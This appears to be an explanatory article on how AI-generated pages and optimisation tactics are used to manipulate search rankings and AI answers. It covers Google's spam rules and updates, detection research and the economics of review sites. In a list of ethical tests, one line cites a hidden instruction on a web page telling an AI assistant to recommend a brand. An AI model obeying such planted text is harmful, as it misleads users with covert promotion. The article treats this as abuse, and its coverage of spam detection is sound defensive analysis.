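# AI-written content and the manipulation of search rankings

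## How search engines rank pages and what text generators change

A search engine finds web pages relevant to a query and ranks them. Readers look mostly at the top of the list, so the order largely determines which publishers get visitors, and publishers have always shaped their pages to rank higher, a practice called search engine optimisation (SEO). A publisher here is anyone who puts pages on the web and wants people to find them, from a newspaper to a shop. A newer branch of SEO, generative engine optimisation (GEO), took its name from a 2023 paper and aims at AI answers, which are texts that a language model writes in reply to a query, usually from web pages and with links to some of them.

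Search optimisation ranges from giving a page a clear title to inventing its customer reviews. Language models have made all of this easier because they can write web pages as well as the answers search engines display. How much a publisher can gain from this depends on the steps a search engine takes between finding a page and showing it in results.

### From a query to an answer

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Search engines do much of their work before that question arrives. Programs called crawlers fetch pages from across the web, and the search provider (the company that runs the engine) stores their text in an index. Much like the index of a book, it shows which pages contain a given word. Current systems also turn text into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that passages with similar meanings get similar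 numbers. A page about killing dandelions can then match a query about weeds.

When a user enters a query, a fast and fairly crude step called retrieval picks a small set of candidate pages from the whole index. A slower model, the ranker, then scores and sorts them. Classic search stops there and returns a page of links.

AI answers add one step before retrieval and another after ranking. First, a language model turns the question into several searches, in a process Google calls query fan-out. For a question about lawn weeds, Google's examples include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Once the results are ranked, the model uses them to write an answer. Google uses both steps in AI Overviews, which put a summary above the links, and AI Mode, which replaces the links with a conversation. Both products draw on the ordinary search index, so a page outside it cannot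 appear in either.

OpenAI's ChatGPT runs searches of its own. To see them, Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about American home internet through OpenAI's programming interface, which returns the search terms and the list of pages along with the answer. ChatGPT split each question into about four keyword-style searches, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its own list and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. That list had little to do with Google's: 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 for the same searches. A publisher who has climbed in Google has not necessarily climbed anywhere else. (The model behind these figures was a small one, GPT-5.4 nano, and the consumer app may behave differently.)

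The model may also receive very little of each page. An industry study, RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), counted 58,000 addresses that ChatGPT retrieved, 5,000 that it cited and only 760 that it opened. For the rest, it used a title, an address and roughly two hundred characters of text. If that holds generally, a publisher who controls those few lines can determine most of the information the model uses from a page.

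### The chance of a citation

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks the chance that an AI answer cites a given page into three factors:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search is used) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieval)

Pr stands for probability. The first factor is there because chatbots answer many questions from memory, without looking anything up.

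Chen and Koudas give realistic values for two of the three factors. ChatGPT cited at least one source in 69% of its answers, which is a fair estimate of how often it searched. When it ran a search on a repeated question, only 7.1% of the earlier answers to that question had lacked a citation, compared with 83.1% when it did not search. Three citations from 26 pages give an average of 0.115 for the last factor. The middle factor depends on the page, so suppose that the search finds the page one time in five. The chance of a citation is then 0.69 × 0.20 × 0.115, or about 1.6%.

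Now suppose the publisher rewrites the page, and the model cites the new version 50% more often once the search has found it. But the new wording matches the searches less well, and retrieval drops from 20% to 12%. The product is now 0.69 × 0.12 × 0.173, or about 1.4%, which is lower than before the rewrite. An experiment that gives the model a fixed set of pages measures only the last factor, so this rewrite would look like a success. Most of the experimental evidence in Martinez's survey comes from experiments of this kind.

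The first factor varies more than the other two. In cloro's *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (August 2026), a vendor's test, ChatGPT searched on 86.5% of commercial prompts and 0.9% of informational ones. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) reports citations in 42.2% of ChatGPT runs on Swiss consumer questions. A page published last week can reach a chatbot's answer only through a search, so the opportunities for manipulation lie mostly in shopping questions, which are also the lucrative ones.

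Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (AEO, answer engine optimisation, is another name for GEO) that the formula's factors multiply correctly only if the engine retrieved every page it cites. Their company sells visibility measurement, but the argument is arithmetic. Outsiders cannot check whether this condition holds on the public interfaces the paper examined, where the engine produces the visible source list together with the answer. Chen and Koudas could check it through the programming interface, and all 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited were in its retrieved lists.

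All of these figures are averages over very unsteady behaviour. Schulte and colleagues put the same questions to four AI search engines every day for about six weeks. Of all the sources that appeared on either of two consecutive days, only 34% to 42% appeared on both. Repeating a question within 24 hours gave almost the same figures, so most of the change is due to chance. Mehri and colleagues calculate that a source that goes uncited in three tries could still have a true citation rate as high as 63%. A single screenshot is equally weak evidence of how often an engine gives the answer shown.

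### What a ranker measures

No ranker can measure usefulness directly. Whether a page helps someone with a weedy lawn depends on what happens in the garden over the following month, but the ranker has only a fraction of a second and some text to work with. It scores features that tend to accompany usefulness, such as words shared with the query, similarity in meaning to the query, or links from other sites. A page can have any of these features without being useful, so a publisher who knows which ones count can raise a page's score without making it more helpful.

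Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model fact sheets on five products and asked it to rank them. They stated in the prompt that the brand names were random and carried no information, but the same fact sheet still made the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. The model was also more likely to cite a source that came first in the input (60% of answers) than the same source when it came last (43%). Martinez reviews experiments in which models had to choose between conflicting pages. The models tended to choose the pages that most directly addressed the question, often over pages with scientific references or a neutral tone.

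Places in a ranking are also scarce. If a lawn page moves from fifth to second, three other pages each drop by one. The number of citations is more flexible, since an answer can cite three pages or ten, but as Martinez notes, the sources' shares of an answer sum to one, so a larger share for one source reduces the share left for the others. A publisher who climbs by adding information that readers lacked at least benefits those readers, whereas one who climbs only by fitting the page to the ranker merely takes places from other publishers and may leave readers with a worse page.

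Competition is weakest where few pages exist. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) introduced the name "data void" for a search term for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or "deeply problematic". Golebiewski and boyd compare "basketball" with "underwater basket weaving", which far fewer people search for and far fewer pages cover. In a data void, a new page is retrieved almost automatically and has no serious competitor in the ranking. People with something to sell or a political agenda can exploit this by publishing first.

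Voids may be more common than they sound. Colorlib, which compiles search statistics, reports that 15% of Google's daily searches are ones it has never received before. AI search adds queries that no human typed. In Chen and Koudas's data, two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 2.7% of their searches, so many of those searches must be new. But an engine that matches by meaning can return pages about related subjects, so a new query does not necessarily lead to a void.

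### From keyword stuffing to generated text

By 1996, the manipulation of search indexes was already called spamdexing. Early engines counted words, so site owners stuffed their pages with popular search terms, sometimes in white text on a white background. When engines began to treat links as votes, spammers bought links and built link farms, networks of sites that existed to link to one another. Content farms paid writers small sums for shallow articles on whatever people were searching for, until Google's Panda update of 2011 lowered many of them in its results. Article spinning replaced words in someone else's text with synonyms so that duplicate filters would miss the copy. Each trick exploited the ranking methods of its time, and each had a weakness. Stuffed and spun pages read badly, link farms left a visible pattern, and content farms had to pay writers.

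Text generators remove much of that, starting with writers' wages. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at $5 per million tokens of output and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 50 cents. A token is a fragment of a word, and a thousand-word page is about 1,400 tokens. A thousand such pages therefore cost about $7 with the more expensive model and 70 cents with the cheaper one, before hosting and any checking. A page is profitable if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. Nobody would pay a human writer $50 for a page that earns ten cents in advertising over its lifetime, but somebody will generate one for under a cent. This makes it profitable to target the many rare queries where data voids are found. Google's rule against "scaled content abuse" targets this kind of mass production.

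A text generator can also easily write the same lawn advice a hundred times, with a new structure and new examples each time and no garbled sentences. A filter that looks for shared strings of words won't catch these copies. The search provider has to compare meanings instead, but similar meaning is a poor sign of copying because honest pages about lawn care also give similar advice.

Automatic revision is the change with the least precedent. A publisher can have a model rewrite a page, run the old and new versions through a ranker, keep whichever scores higher, and repeat the process unattended. Martinez describes several research systems that learn their own rewriting rules instead of following fixed ones. Some achieve substantial gains, but mostly in tests where the set of competing documents is fixed in advance, and they remain expensive to run. The process is harder to run against a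 live search engine because the answers fluctuate so much that each comparison needs many repetitions, and Google's spam policies forbid automated queries for checking rankings. The practical option is to test revisions on a substitute ranker and hope that the gains carry over to the real one.

### Who draws the line

Google's rules matter most because of its size. *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* (2026), which draws on data from the analytics firm StatCounter, covers the visits that search engines send to websites but excludes AI assistants. Momentic ranks seven AI assistants by visits to their own sites, and SeoProfy reports StatCounter's count of the visits that chatbots send to other websites. BrightEdge's *AI Market Pulse* compares search engines and AI platforms on one scale.

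| Measure | Period | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits sent to websites by search engines | September 2026 | Google 89.94%, Bing 5.29%, Yahoo 1.36%, Yandex 1.31%, DuckDuckGo 0.74% | *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* |
| Visits to the sites of seven AI assistants | October 2026 | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7%; below 4% each for DeepSeek and Grok, below 1% each for Perplexity and Copilot | Momentic |
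| Visits sent to websites by AI chatbots | September 2026 | ChatGPT 80.48%, Gemini 10.91% | SeoProfy |
| Visits sent to websites by search engines and AI platforms together | September 2026 | Google 86.3%, all AI platforms 2.25% | BrightEdge |

The 2.25% figure understates the reach of AI answers because people who read an answer often have no reason to click. It also seems to exclude visits from Google's own AI answers, which are hard to separate from the rest of Google's traffic. Colorlib reports that AI Overviews have 2.5 billion users and appeared on about 48% of tracked queries by February 2026. Google, which has the largest search engine, probably also shows the most AI answers.

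Google defines spam as techniques used "to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". Since May 2026 the definition has expressly included attempts to manipulate its AI answers. A page can therefore be spam without deceiving any readers. Every optimiser tries to get content featured prominently, so the definition depends mostly on what counts as manipulation, which Google judges mainly by purpose. A garden centre may write pages on the questions its customers ask, but if it makes a separate page for every possible phrasing, primarily to influence rankings, Google treats that as spam. In principle, two firms could publish identical pages and only one would be breaking the rule. The trade's terms, white-hat for optimisation that search providers accept and black-hat for what they forbid, are unclear in the same way.

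Martinez proposes four tests that look mainly at the text. Applied to a firm that sells weedkiller, they come out roughly as follows:

1. The facts and their qualifications stay true. The firm may move "works within two weeks" to the top of the page, but it may not drop "on young weeds only".
2. The evidence is authentic. Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references, which rules out a testimonial from a gardener who does not exist.
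3. The page informs readers and gives the model no hidden orders. An invisible line telling an AI assistant to recommend this brand fails.
4. The firm discloses its commercial interest and does not invent faults in its rivals' products. An "independent" comparison site that it secretly owns fails.

A page has to pass all four tests. They are easier to apply than a test of motive, at least for someone who can check the facts, but they differ from Google's rule. Ten thousand accurate, openly commercial pages about weeds would pass all four, but would still count as spam under Google's policy if they added nothing for readers.

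### Three senses of fairness

People who call a ranking unfair can mean different things. A publisher usually means that pages should rank on merit, with the more helpful page higher regardless of who wrote it or how little they know about rankers. The rankings in Chen and Koudas's brand-name experiment fail that standard even though nobody cheated.

For users, fairness means that nobody presents advertising to them as advice. Martinez warns that sponsored or optimised material can shape an AI answer without the disclosure that conventional advertising requires. This can happen even when the ranking is right on the merits, because the best weedkiller may also be one that someone is secretly promoting.

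Fair enforcement requires a search provider to apply the same rule in the same way to large publishers, small publishers and itself. Google states that its spam policies cover results from its own properties. It also reserves the right to act against spam practices it has not listed, which leaves a good deal to its judgement.

These aims can conflict. A loose filter against promotion favours whoever can produce the most pages. A strict one protects users, but Martinez points out that it may also penalise small publishers who honestly describe what they sell.

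## Mass-produced pages and Google's rule against them

If each visit to a web page earns one cent in advertising, a page that costs $50 to write needs 5,000 visits to break even, while a generated page that costs five cents, including hosting and a little checking, needs five.

Mass production can pay even when nearly every page fails, so the publisher doesn't have to know in advance which pages will attract readers. A thousand generated pages cost $50 in total. If 990 of them never get a visit and the other ten get 500 each, the publisher recovers the money. A thousand pages by human writers would cost $50,000 and need five million visits to break even. Search engines still have to crawl and sort the pages nobody visits.

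Cheap pages also make penalties less effective. A search provider that removes a five-cent page after its sixth visit has acted too late, unless the publisher also loses something more valuable, such as its other pages' rankings.

### The "SEO heist"

In late November 2023, the marketer Jake Ward publicly described an "SEO heist". According to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026), Ward exported the sitemap of Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. A sitemap is a file that lists a site's pages for crawlers, so it also shows competitors which topics the site's owner thought worth covering.

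Ward claimed 3.6 million visits. If they all went to the new articles, each article got 2,000 on average, worth $20 at one cent a visit. At that rate, articles that cost $50 each would have lost money, while five-cent articles would have earned 400 times their cost. Causal presumably wanted customers more than advertising revenue, so the value of a visit could have been quite different. Some of those visits would presumably have gone to Exceljet otherwise.

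The 3.6 million figure comes from Ward, a marketer, and the project advertised Ward's skill. Rijo, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that Causal's traffic fell from about 610,000 visits in early October 2023 to 190,000 by mid-December, a drop of 69%. Ward posted about the project between those dates, so the decline may have begun before anyone outside the project had heard of it. The two traffic figures alone are not enough to establish whether Google acted against the site.

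### A rule about purpose and value

At the time, Google had an old rule against "automatically generated content". It had narrowed the rule in April 2022 to material intended to manipulate rankings, and in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, it published guidance that accepted appropriate uses of AI. On March 5, 2024, Google replaced the old rule with one against scaled content abuse and added rules on expired domains and on third-party content hosted by established sites. Elizabeth Tucker, a director of product management at Google, wrote that the scaled content abuse rule applied "whether automation, humans or a combination are involved".

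Google's current policy forbids generating many pages primarily to manipulate rankings rather than help users. The typical case is a large amount of unoriginal content with little or no value, "no matter how it's created". Google's examples include AI-generated pages that add nothing for users, scraped text run through a translator or synonym tool, and groups of sites set up to hide how much their owner publishes. Rijo notes that Google has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers the rule, and volume alone does not break it.

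Google's rule tests a page's purpose and value, which works better than a ban on machine authorship would. A ban would have been easier to state, but publishers could have evaded it by paying someone to edit the output lightly. It would also have prohibited useful automation, such as a generated timetable page for every bus stop in a city, while allowing a content farm staffed by people. The drawbacks of Google's test are that it gives site owners no numerical limit to stay under and requires Google to make a judgement about every large site.

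Google judges whether pages break this rule in two ways. SpamBrain, its machine-learning system for spam, demotes or removes pages without telling their owners. Human reviewers can also impose a manual action, in which case the owner receives a written notice and can appeal through a "reconsideration request". Google also employs quality raters, whose grades help it evaluate its systems but do not change rankings. In its guidelines, Google instructs them to give the lowest grade to sites full of mass-produced, worthless content, even when they can't tell how the owner produced it.

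Pages that Google finds to be spam can lose advertising as well as search traffic. Google's publisher rules bar Google-served ads from pages that violate the spam policies, and since December 2024 Google Ads has rejected ads that lead to pages removed from Search by a manual action. Google can therefore reduce both the number of visits and the revenue per visit in the break-even sum.

### What enforcement has achieved

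When Google announced the rule and changes to its main ranking systems, Tucker projected that low-quality, unoriginal content in search results would fall by 40%. Google later reported a 45% reduction. Outsiders can't reproduce either number because Google decided which content counted as unhelpful and did the counting itself.

Ray (2026), in *It Works Until It Doesn't*, tracked more than 220 sites whose owners or software vendors had publicly named them as customers of AI writing tools. By May 2026, 54% had lost at least 30% of their peak search traffic, 39% had lost at least half, and 22% had lost at least three quarters. The typical site added pages quickly for six to twelve months, and its traffic peaked three to six months after its page count did. It then lost most of the gain within the following year, and many sites ended up with less traffic than they had started with.

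Ray, a consultant who helps companies recover from Google's updates, does not claim that the tools caused the losses. The traffic figures are estimates from the SEO firm Ahrefs, and many of the sites had deleted pages themselves. The sample is also biased, because vendors publicise customers who are doing well, and a site chosen near its peak will probably decline somewhat whatever Google does. Ray had no comparison group of similar sites that wrote their own pages, so it's impossible to say how much of the 54% is ordinary decline, although losses of three quarters are harder to explain that way.

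If Ray's timeline is roughly right, a publisher can expect many months of traffic before it drops, which is plenty of time for a five-cent page to get its five visits. An established company has more to lose, because its older pages can lose traffic too. The rule therefore deters firms with established reputations far more than it deters people who can abandon a site and start another.

### The August 2026 spam update

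Google announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to its automated spam detection. The August 2025 update took 27 days to roll out. PPC Land (2026) lists three more by the following August: one in March 2026 that finished in a record 19.5 hours, one in June, and one that Google (2026) logged from August 18 to 21. *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) reports another in September that took two weeks. According to an attendee at an event in Europe, Google attributed the frequent updates to the growth in new content and said it was using AI to catch more spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*).

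The most detailed descriptions of sites hit in August come from the consultant Glenn Gabe, in GSQI's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026). Gabe examined four and withheld their names:

- A site in a sensitive field, the kind where bad information can damage someone's health or finances, disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 queries. It had used templates to make pages for many countries and filled them out with AI text.
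- A shop front built automatically from Amazon's product data, with long AI-written passages under the listings, disappeared for more than 14,000 queries.
- A product-information site with 1.5 million indexed pages fell across all its sections. Templates produced about 85% of the pages, but the site also had contributions from users that looked genuine to Gabe.
- A site with 250,000 pages on what Gabe calls a risky subject, which sent visitors on to an even riskier site, lost rankings for close to 25,000 queries.

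Gabe's four cases don't establish that AI text was the update's main target, a view relayed in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026). All four sites mass-produced pages, but Gabe reports AI text on only two. Four badly damaged sites selected by a consultant are also a poor guide to the update's overall effects.

*The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder* (Fernandez, 2026) reports on a larger study by the SEO firm SE Ranking, which covers 100,000 American search terms. In the study, 16.71% of the pages in Google's top ten fell below position 100 between August 17 and 22, compared with 9.2% in a five-day period in July without an announced update. If the July period was typical, about 55% of the pages that dropped out in August would have done so anyway (9.2 divided by 16.71). A site owner who lost a ranking that week therefore can't safely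 conclude that Google had classed the site as spam.

SE Ranking did not examine which pages or sites had fallen, so its study can't show what they had in common. A much smaller Spanish comparison suggests the damage was concentrated. Luxury Bazaar's *Google August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), a round-up of other people's findings, describes eight web projects that Álvaro Peña de Luna tracked. Seven had a normal week. The eighth, an events project, lost 33.7% of its top-ten rankings, up from 9.3% in the week used for comparison.

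Such sites can lose visibility in Google's general ranking updates as well as its spam updates. The general update of November 2026 reduced the visibility of template-built folders and subdomains on some sites. Taylor (2026) compares it to the 2011 update against content farms in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*.

### Google's research on detecting AI spam

In June 2026, Montti reported in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* on Google research into why filters that judge one item at a time may no longer be enough. The underlying paper, *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, is about video channels, not web search. Their method gets around the weakness of duplicate filters by looking for groups of accounts that one operator probably controls.

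The system has two main parts. One groups channels by technical traces and behaviour, such as when they upload and how they use Google's programming interfaces. The other evaluates their content. A first model condenses each channel's video, sound, transcripts and publishing pace into a short text summary. A second language model, which Google has fine-tuned on examples of spam, scores the channel from that summary. Google acts automatically on channels with very high scores, clears those with very low ones, and sends the rest to human reviewers. A channel normally becomes a target only if it belongs to a suspicious group and carries suspicious content, which protects individuals who are merely experimenting with AI tools.

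For synthetic narrated stories, the model's automatic decisions against channels were correct 95% of the time (its precision) and caught 83% of violators (its recall). For sexual material, the precision was the same but the recall was only 68%. Google deliberately set the thresholds to make fewer false accusations, accepting that it would miss some spam.

Google has also published two abstracts under the same title, with different results. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system in use on a major video platform, where it led to the removal of 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) describe an evaluation on 16,250 candidate channels a week, with a false-positive rate below 0.05%, or at most about eight innocent channels per weekly batch. The first abstract reports saving about 83 hours of human work and the second more than 1,100 hours a week,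 so they almost certainly describe different tests. In a companion paper, *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues say that AI agents that investigate suspicious groups save time, but they give no measurements.

It isn't known whether Google uses this method in Search, where it would have fewer traces to work with because website owners don't upload pages through a Google account. But outsiders can find some groups of spam sites. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for mostly machine-written sites that shared an advertising account or an affiliate tag, the code that credits a site with a sale. The largest group had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts, all paid through one account with AdSense, Google's own advertising service. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. At five cents a post,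 the group would have cost about $14,500. Google issues the AdSense account numbers, so it could presumably find such groups more easily than academics can.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Published estimates of how much web content is AI-written range from 7% to 74%, largely because researchers count different things. A 2025 Ahrefs study of 900,000 new pages estimated that 74% contained at least some AI content. The 7% is He and Govindan's estimate of the share of sites, old and new, whose prose is mostly machine-written.

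The best estimate for the web as a whole is that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. It comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

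Their main improvement on earlier work is a correction for detector errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4% of human ones. On a web with no AI text at all, it would still flag 4% of pages. If it flags 20% today, the true share is

(0.20 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) ≈ 21%

Visokay and colleagues refine this correction by using separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site. They estimate false alarms mostly from pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody published AI text. The statistical margin for their 24% is narrow, from 22.9% to 24.4%, but it assumes the error rates are about right for the newest models too.

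AI text is less common on the sites readers are most likely to see. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, the link-based score on which Google built its first ranking system. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked group and 27.5% in the least-linked group, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The 24% is not an estimate of spam, because a dog-walking service that uses a chatbot to edit its home page counts the same as a spam operation.

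He and Govindan come closer to measuring mass production because they look for sites where a model wrote most of the text. They scored 15 pages per site with Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to language models, and classified each site from the pattern of scores. The method missed 15.2% of machine-written test sites when it used one page per site, but only 1.5% when it used 15. With 15 pages, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites.

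They then ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing between February and August 2025. At least one mostly machine-written site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries. Such sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others, so Bing barely demoted them. Bulk-produced sites could therefore reach users of a major search engine, though these results are not direct evidence about Google.

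In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-generated pages among the sources cited in AI answers. They used a proprietary detector, and He and Govindan object that the accuracy of such tools is unknown.

| What the researchers examined | Period | What they counted | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in many languages | August 2026 | Any AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
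| English-language sites new to the archive | First half of 2026 | Mostly machine-written sites | 20.9% | He and Govindan |
| Sites in Bing's results for how-to queries | February to August 2025 | Mostly machine-written sites | 13.6% | He and Govindan |

He and Govindan's two figures are almost certainly too low. Their method caught none of the 67 new sites they made with the website builder Wix in September 2026. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram, a commercial detector, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a separate test, but the test cost about $100. That is nearly eight cents a page, more than the five cents it takes to make one. Google would pay less per page because it can build its own detectors, but it has vastly more pages to check.

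About 80% of the machine-written sites in the study's archive had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of the rest. The machine-written sites were also much less likely to offer subscriptions, newsletters or other reasons to return. Both findings fit the break-even arithmetic, in which a site can profit from five visits and so has little need for loyal readers.

### Judging purpose from the outside

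Google can't see why a publisher made a page. A publisher of a million accurate pages of spare-part specifications has a lot in common with a publisher of a million empty ones. Both fill templates from a database, publish faster than any staff could write, and want search traffic. An obvious objection to the rule is that Google has to guess which is which, and that its wrong guesses hurt honest high-volume publishers.

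In principle, Google can infer a publisher's intent from conduct, as courts do all the time. Publishing near-identical text on 30 sites under invented names is considerable evidence of an intent to manipulate rankings. The rule also depends on whether the pages have any value for users, which a reviewer can judge by reading some of them. A parts catalogue with correct measurements, for example, does have value.

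The objection is stronger when it concerns error rates. He and Govindan give an example about detectors of AI text that applies equally to spam. If 5% of sites are guilty and a system wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, about a sixth of the flagged sites are innocent, even if the system catches every guilty one. Gabe's third case could be difficult to judge, because the site's templated pages mostly repeated information available elsewhere, but the update also hurt the section where real people had contributed. Ray recalls that Google's 2023 and 2024 updates hurt small publishers of original, human-written articles who had followed SEO formulas too closely, and that many affected by the 2023 update have never recovered.

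Google replies that volume alone breaks no rule, that people review sites where needed, and that owners can ask it to reconsider. This is a decent answer for manual actions, but it doesn't help much with SpamBrain, because owners get no notice from it and so have no explanation to dispute. The owner of a site demoted by mistake can remove weak pages from Search and wait for the automated systems to reassess the site, which usually takes months, but the site may have no weak pages to remove.

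Google could answer the objection better by publishing how often its spam systems are wrong, as it did for the video system. *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026) warned of possible collateral damage from the update, and nobody outside the company can say how much there was. Google had refused to tell Search Engine Roundtable (2025) even what share of searches its August 2025 update affected.

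## Product reviews: optimised pages and independent testers

To test an air purifier properly, a reviewer has to get one, run it in a closed room and measure how quickly it clears smoke. A site run only for affiliate commissions can write a similar page from the manufacturer's description. Sites that do the testing earn these commissions too, and a search engine has little more than the two pages to go on when ranking them.

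According to HouseFresh, a small independent site that reviews air purifiers, the founder of the review site Wirecutter said its articles took 30 to 200 hours each. HouseFresh earns a 3% commission, or $3.60 on a $120 purifier. At $30 an hour, a 30-hour article costs $900 and needs 250 such sales to break even, while a page that costs five cents to generate makes a profit on its first sale.

### A year of "best" lists

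In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues measured how common affiliate pages were in search results around the time ChatGPT appeared. They wrote 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results for each from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They reached Google through Startpage, a privacy service that passes queries on to it. DuckDuckGo's results were almost the same as Bing's. After a first collection in August 2022, they repeated this about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They counted each page's affiliate links, words and headings, and measured how readable and repetitive its text was. As a baseline, they ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research engine that ranks an archive of popular pages mainly by matching words.

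Affiliate links appeared on 29% of Google's results, 42% of Bing's and 18% of ChatNoir's. The figure for the whole archive was 2.35%, but a search for the best headphones should return more shopping pages than a random sample of the web. The comparison with ChatNoir also needs adjusting, because only 39% of its results were reviews, compared with 54% of Google's and 59% of Bing's. If ChatNoir had returned reviews as often as Google, its affiliate share would have been roughly 25%, not far below Google's. The same adjustment for Bing gives roughly 27%, well below Bing's 42%.

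Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links. The correlation between a page's rank number and its links was −0.99, but this was calculated from the averages at 20 ranks, so it is a poor guide to individual pages. For most of the year, the average on Google fell by about 0.2 links per rank, so a page in first place had around four more affiliate links than one in twentieth. This doesn't show that Google rewarded the links, because a site that earns more from a page can also spend more on promoting it.

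The top pages were longer, easier to read and more repetitive, which Bevendorff and colleagues take as signs of lower quality. One of their two measures of repetition is the number of different words divided by the total, which falls as a text gets longer, so it partly reflects length. It also fell on all the search engines during the year, and longer pages could account for some of that decline.

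The study did not separate machine-written text from human-written text. It describes some content as "potentially AI-generated", but the researchers ran no detector, and human content farms can produce the same thin lists. A later study by He and Govindan did count machine-written sites on Bing, but for how-to queries, not product reviews.

Google's ranking updates reduced spam, but usually only temporarily. Outright spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of an update, but some of the more persistent ones came back. Pages heavy with affiliate links fell after updates and then slowly regained ground. On Bing, the link count at the 95th percentile, which tracks the most link-heavy pages, dropped by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, so the study doesn't simply show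 that Google got worse.

Magazines were the most common type of newcomer among the sites that appeared most often in Google's results. Of the 45 sites that Bevendorff and colleagues classified there, 14 were magazines or similar publications and only one was an authentic review site.

### HouseFresh against the magazines

Danny Ashton and Gisele Navarro run HouseFresh, which buys the air purifiers it reviews and tests them with burning incense sticks (Owen, 2024). In February 2024, HouseFresh published an article accusing Google of ranking famous magazines above sites that do real tests. Its main example was *Better Homes & Gardens*, which then ranked first for "best air purifier for pets". The magazine said it had tested 67 purifiers in a laboratory in Iowa, but had published no individual reviews or test data. Archived copies of its page show that it did not mention testing on July 6, 2022.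 By July 26, the day before Google announced an update on product reviews, the magazine claimed to have tested 38 purifiers.

*Real Simple*, also owned by Dotdash Meredith, named the same expert and credited the same photographer. BuzzFeed based its list of 22 purifiers mostly on Amazon customer reviews and did not claim to have tested them.

The dates are good evidence that the magazine wrote its page with Google's update in mind, but weaker evidence that nobody tested the products. HouseFresh conceded that Dotdash Meredith might have paid a laboratory to test them. HouseFresh also competes with these magazines for the same commissions. Its later allegation that Dotdash Meredith deliberately "swarmed" small sites' best topics with articles relies on one anonymous former employee.

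In May 2024, HouseFresh (2024) reported that its visitors from Google had fallen from 4,000 a day in October 2023 to 200 a day. It blamed Google's general ranking update of March 2024 for a 91% loss. If the 91% covers only the March drop, the site had about 2,200 daily visitors just before the update, and nearly half of the total loss had already happened. PPC Land (2025) attributes the whole loss to the "helpful content" update of September 2023, which was meant to demote pages written for search engines instead of people.

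Google responded in March 2024 with a rule on third-party content hosted by established sites, and that August with an update intended partly to help small and independent sites. In October it invited affected site owners to a meeting, where Pandu Nayak, its chief search scientist, told them "I am very very sorry" but declined to promise a recovery. According to attendees, Google accepted that many of the sites had "nothing wrong" with their content, and its engineers could not find out why some had fallen in the rankings.

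In October 2025, Navarro shared a graph that put HouseFresh's search visibility above its peak before September 2023, according to PPC Land. Navarro credited the recovery to "hard work and a lot of luck", along with Google's later updates, the rule on third-party content and a popular YouTube channel. Higher visibility does not necessarily mean higher income, however, and by then the business had changed. Ashton had let most of the team go, leaving three people, according to *How HouseFresh Became the Internet’s Most Trusted Air Purifier Resource*, an interview published by the purifier maker Smart Air. In AdExchanger's *HouseFresh Clears The Air On Google’s Changing Search Experience*, Navarro described a move towards video and reader subscriptions and said the site should not count on search traffic "at all".

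PPC Land calls HouseFresh one of the few documented recoveries. The British gaming site GGRecon closed, and the Spanish car site Test Coches lost three million monthly readers.

### Three explanations for lost visits

A review site can lose visitors because rivals optimise their pages, because a search provider's quality update wrongly demotes it, or because an AI answer removes the need to click. Site owners can look for signs of these causes in Google's Search Console, a free tool that lists how often a page appeared for each query, its average position and the clicks it received.

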